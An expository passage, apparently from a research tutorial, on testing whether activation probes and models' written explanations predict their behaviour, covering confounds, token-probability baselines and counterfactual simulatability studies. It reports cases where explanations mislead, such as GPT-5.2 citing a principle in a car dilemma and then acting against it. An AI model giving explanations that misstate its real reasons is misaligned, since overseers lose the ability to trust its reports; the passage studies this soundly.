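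Even after these controls, the probe and the label may agree because both depend on the same feature of the comment. For example, a probe might detect rude words, which also make the model answer "harmful". The probe would then match the label on most comments but be wrong about a polite threat or a friendly joke full of swearing. Including such comments in the test set can reveal this.

A probe can also be accurate but redundant. If it predicts a direct label from the end of the prompt, the researcher could get the same label by letting the model write one more token. A probe is more useful when it predicts a reasoned label before a long chain of thought, or a harmful action before the model takes it.

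A model's token probabilities may contain most of what a probe finds. Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" to all 1,200 of Villuri and colleagues' logic problems, although half of the conclusions did not follow. A probe that always predicted "YES" would have matched its behaviour perfectly. The probe they trained on correct answers had an AUROC of 0.964, but the difference between the model's raw scores for "YES" and "NO" gave 0.887 without any probe, so the probe's result may not show hidden knowledge. The score for "YES" was higher on every problem, and moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

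For Qwen3-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.989 and the raw scores had an AUROC of 0.980. A researcher should therefore check whether the token probabilities are good enough before training a probe for a direct label.

### The same test for written reasoning

Researchers can also test whether written reasoning helps predict a model's behaviour. Suppose a model labels "Nobody here wants you. Find another forum." harmful, giving the reason that it tells someone to leave. A reader who trusts this explanation would expect the model to label "Nobody here wants you to leave" harmless. If the model labels it harmful because of the word "Nobody", the explanation has misled the reader.

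*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed this kind of test, called counterfactual simulatability. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much the explanation adds. A second language model, the predictor, sees a question, the first model's answer and a slightly different question. It predicts the answer to the different question, once without the explanation and once with it. Their measure, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is

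NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 75% to 83%, the gain is 0.08/0.25 = 0.32, so it removes about a third of the errors.

The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 7,000 pairs of questions about topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Explanations helped the predictors for every model, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The models gave their explanations before or after the answer at random. The conclusion was the same when the predictors saw the chain of thought instead of the explanation.

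Some explanations were seriously misleading despite the average gain. For 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. But when the men and women swapped places, it swerved into the men.

To test whether a model's explanations contain information specific to that model, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In the GPT-5 family, for example, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Another model's explanation therefore provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, although it could not describe what had happened inside the first model. Most of the gain seems to come from good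 general reasons for the answer, and a smaller part from information specific to the model.

The predictor can also affect the result. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that predictors often seemed to solve the task themselves and make little use of the explanation. The original model had got half of the test cases wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct answer would have matched the model 50% of the time. On several datasets, predictors given only a task description and the class names matched the model more than 70% of the time. Mayne and colleagues' subtraction allows for this, because the predictor has the same abilities in both conditions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) makes a similar comparison with both human users and language models.

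Random variation in the answers limits the possible gain, as it does for a probe. Even predicting Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have scored only 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for its explanations.

The gain also depended on the subject, at 42.8% for predicting diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Judging harmfulness is probably more like judging moral dilemmas, so a forum operator should measure the gain on altered versions of real comments. Testing a probe on the same altered comments would show whether the written reasoning or the activations better predict the model's labels.
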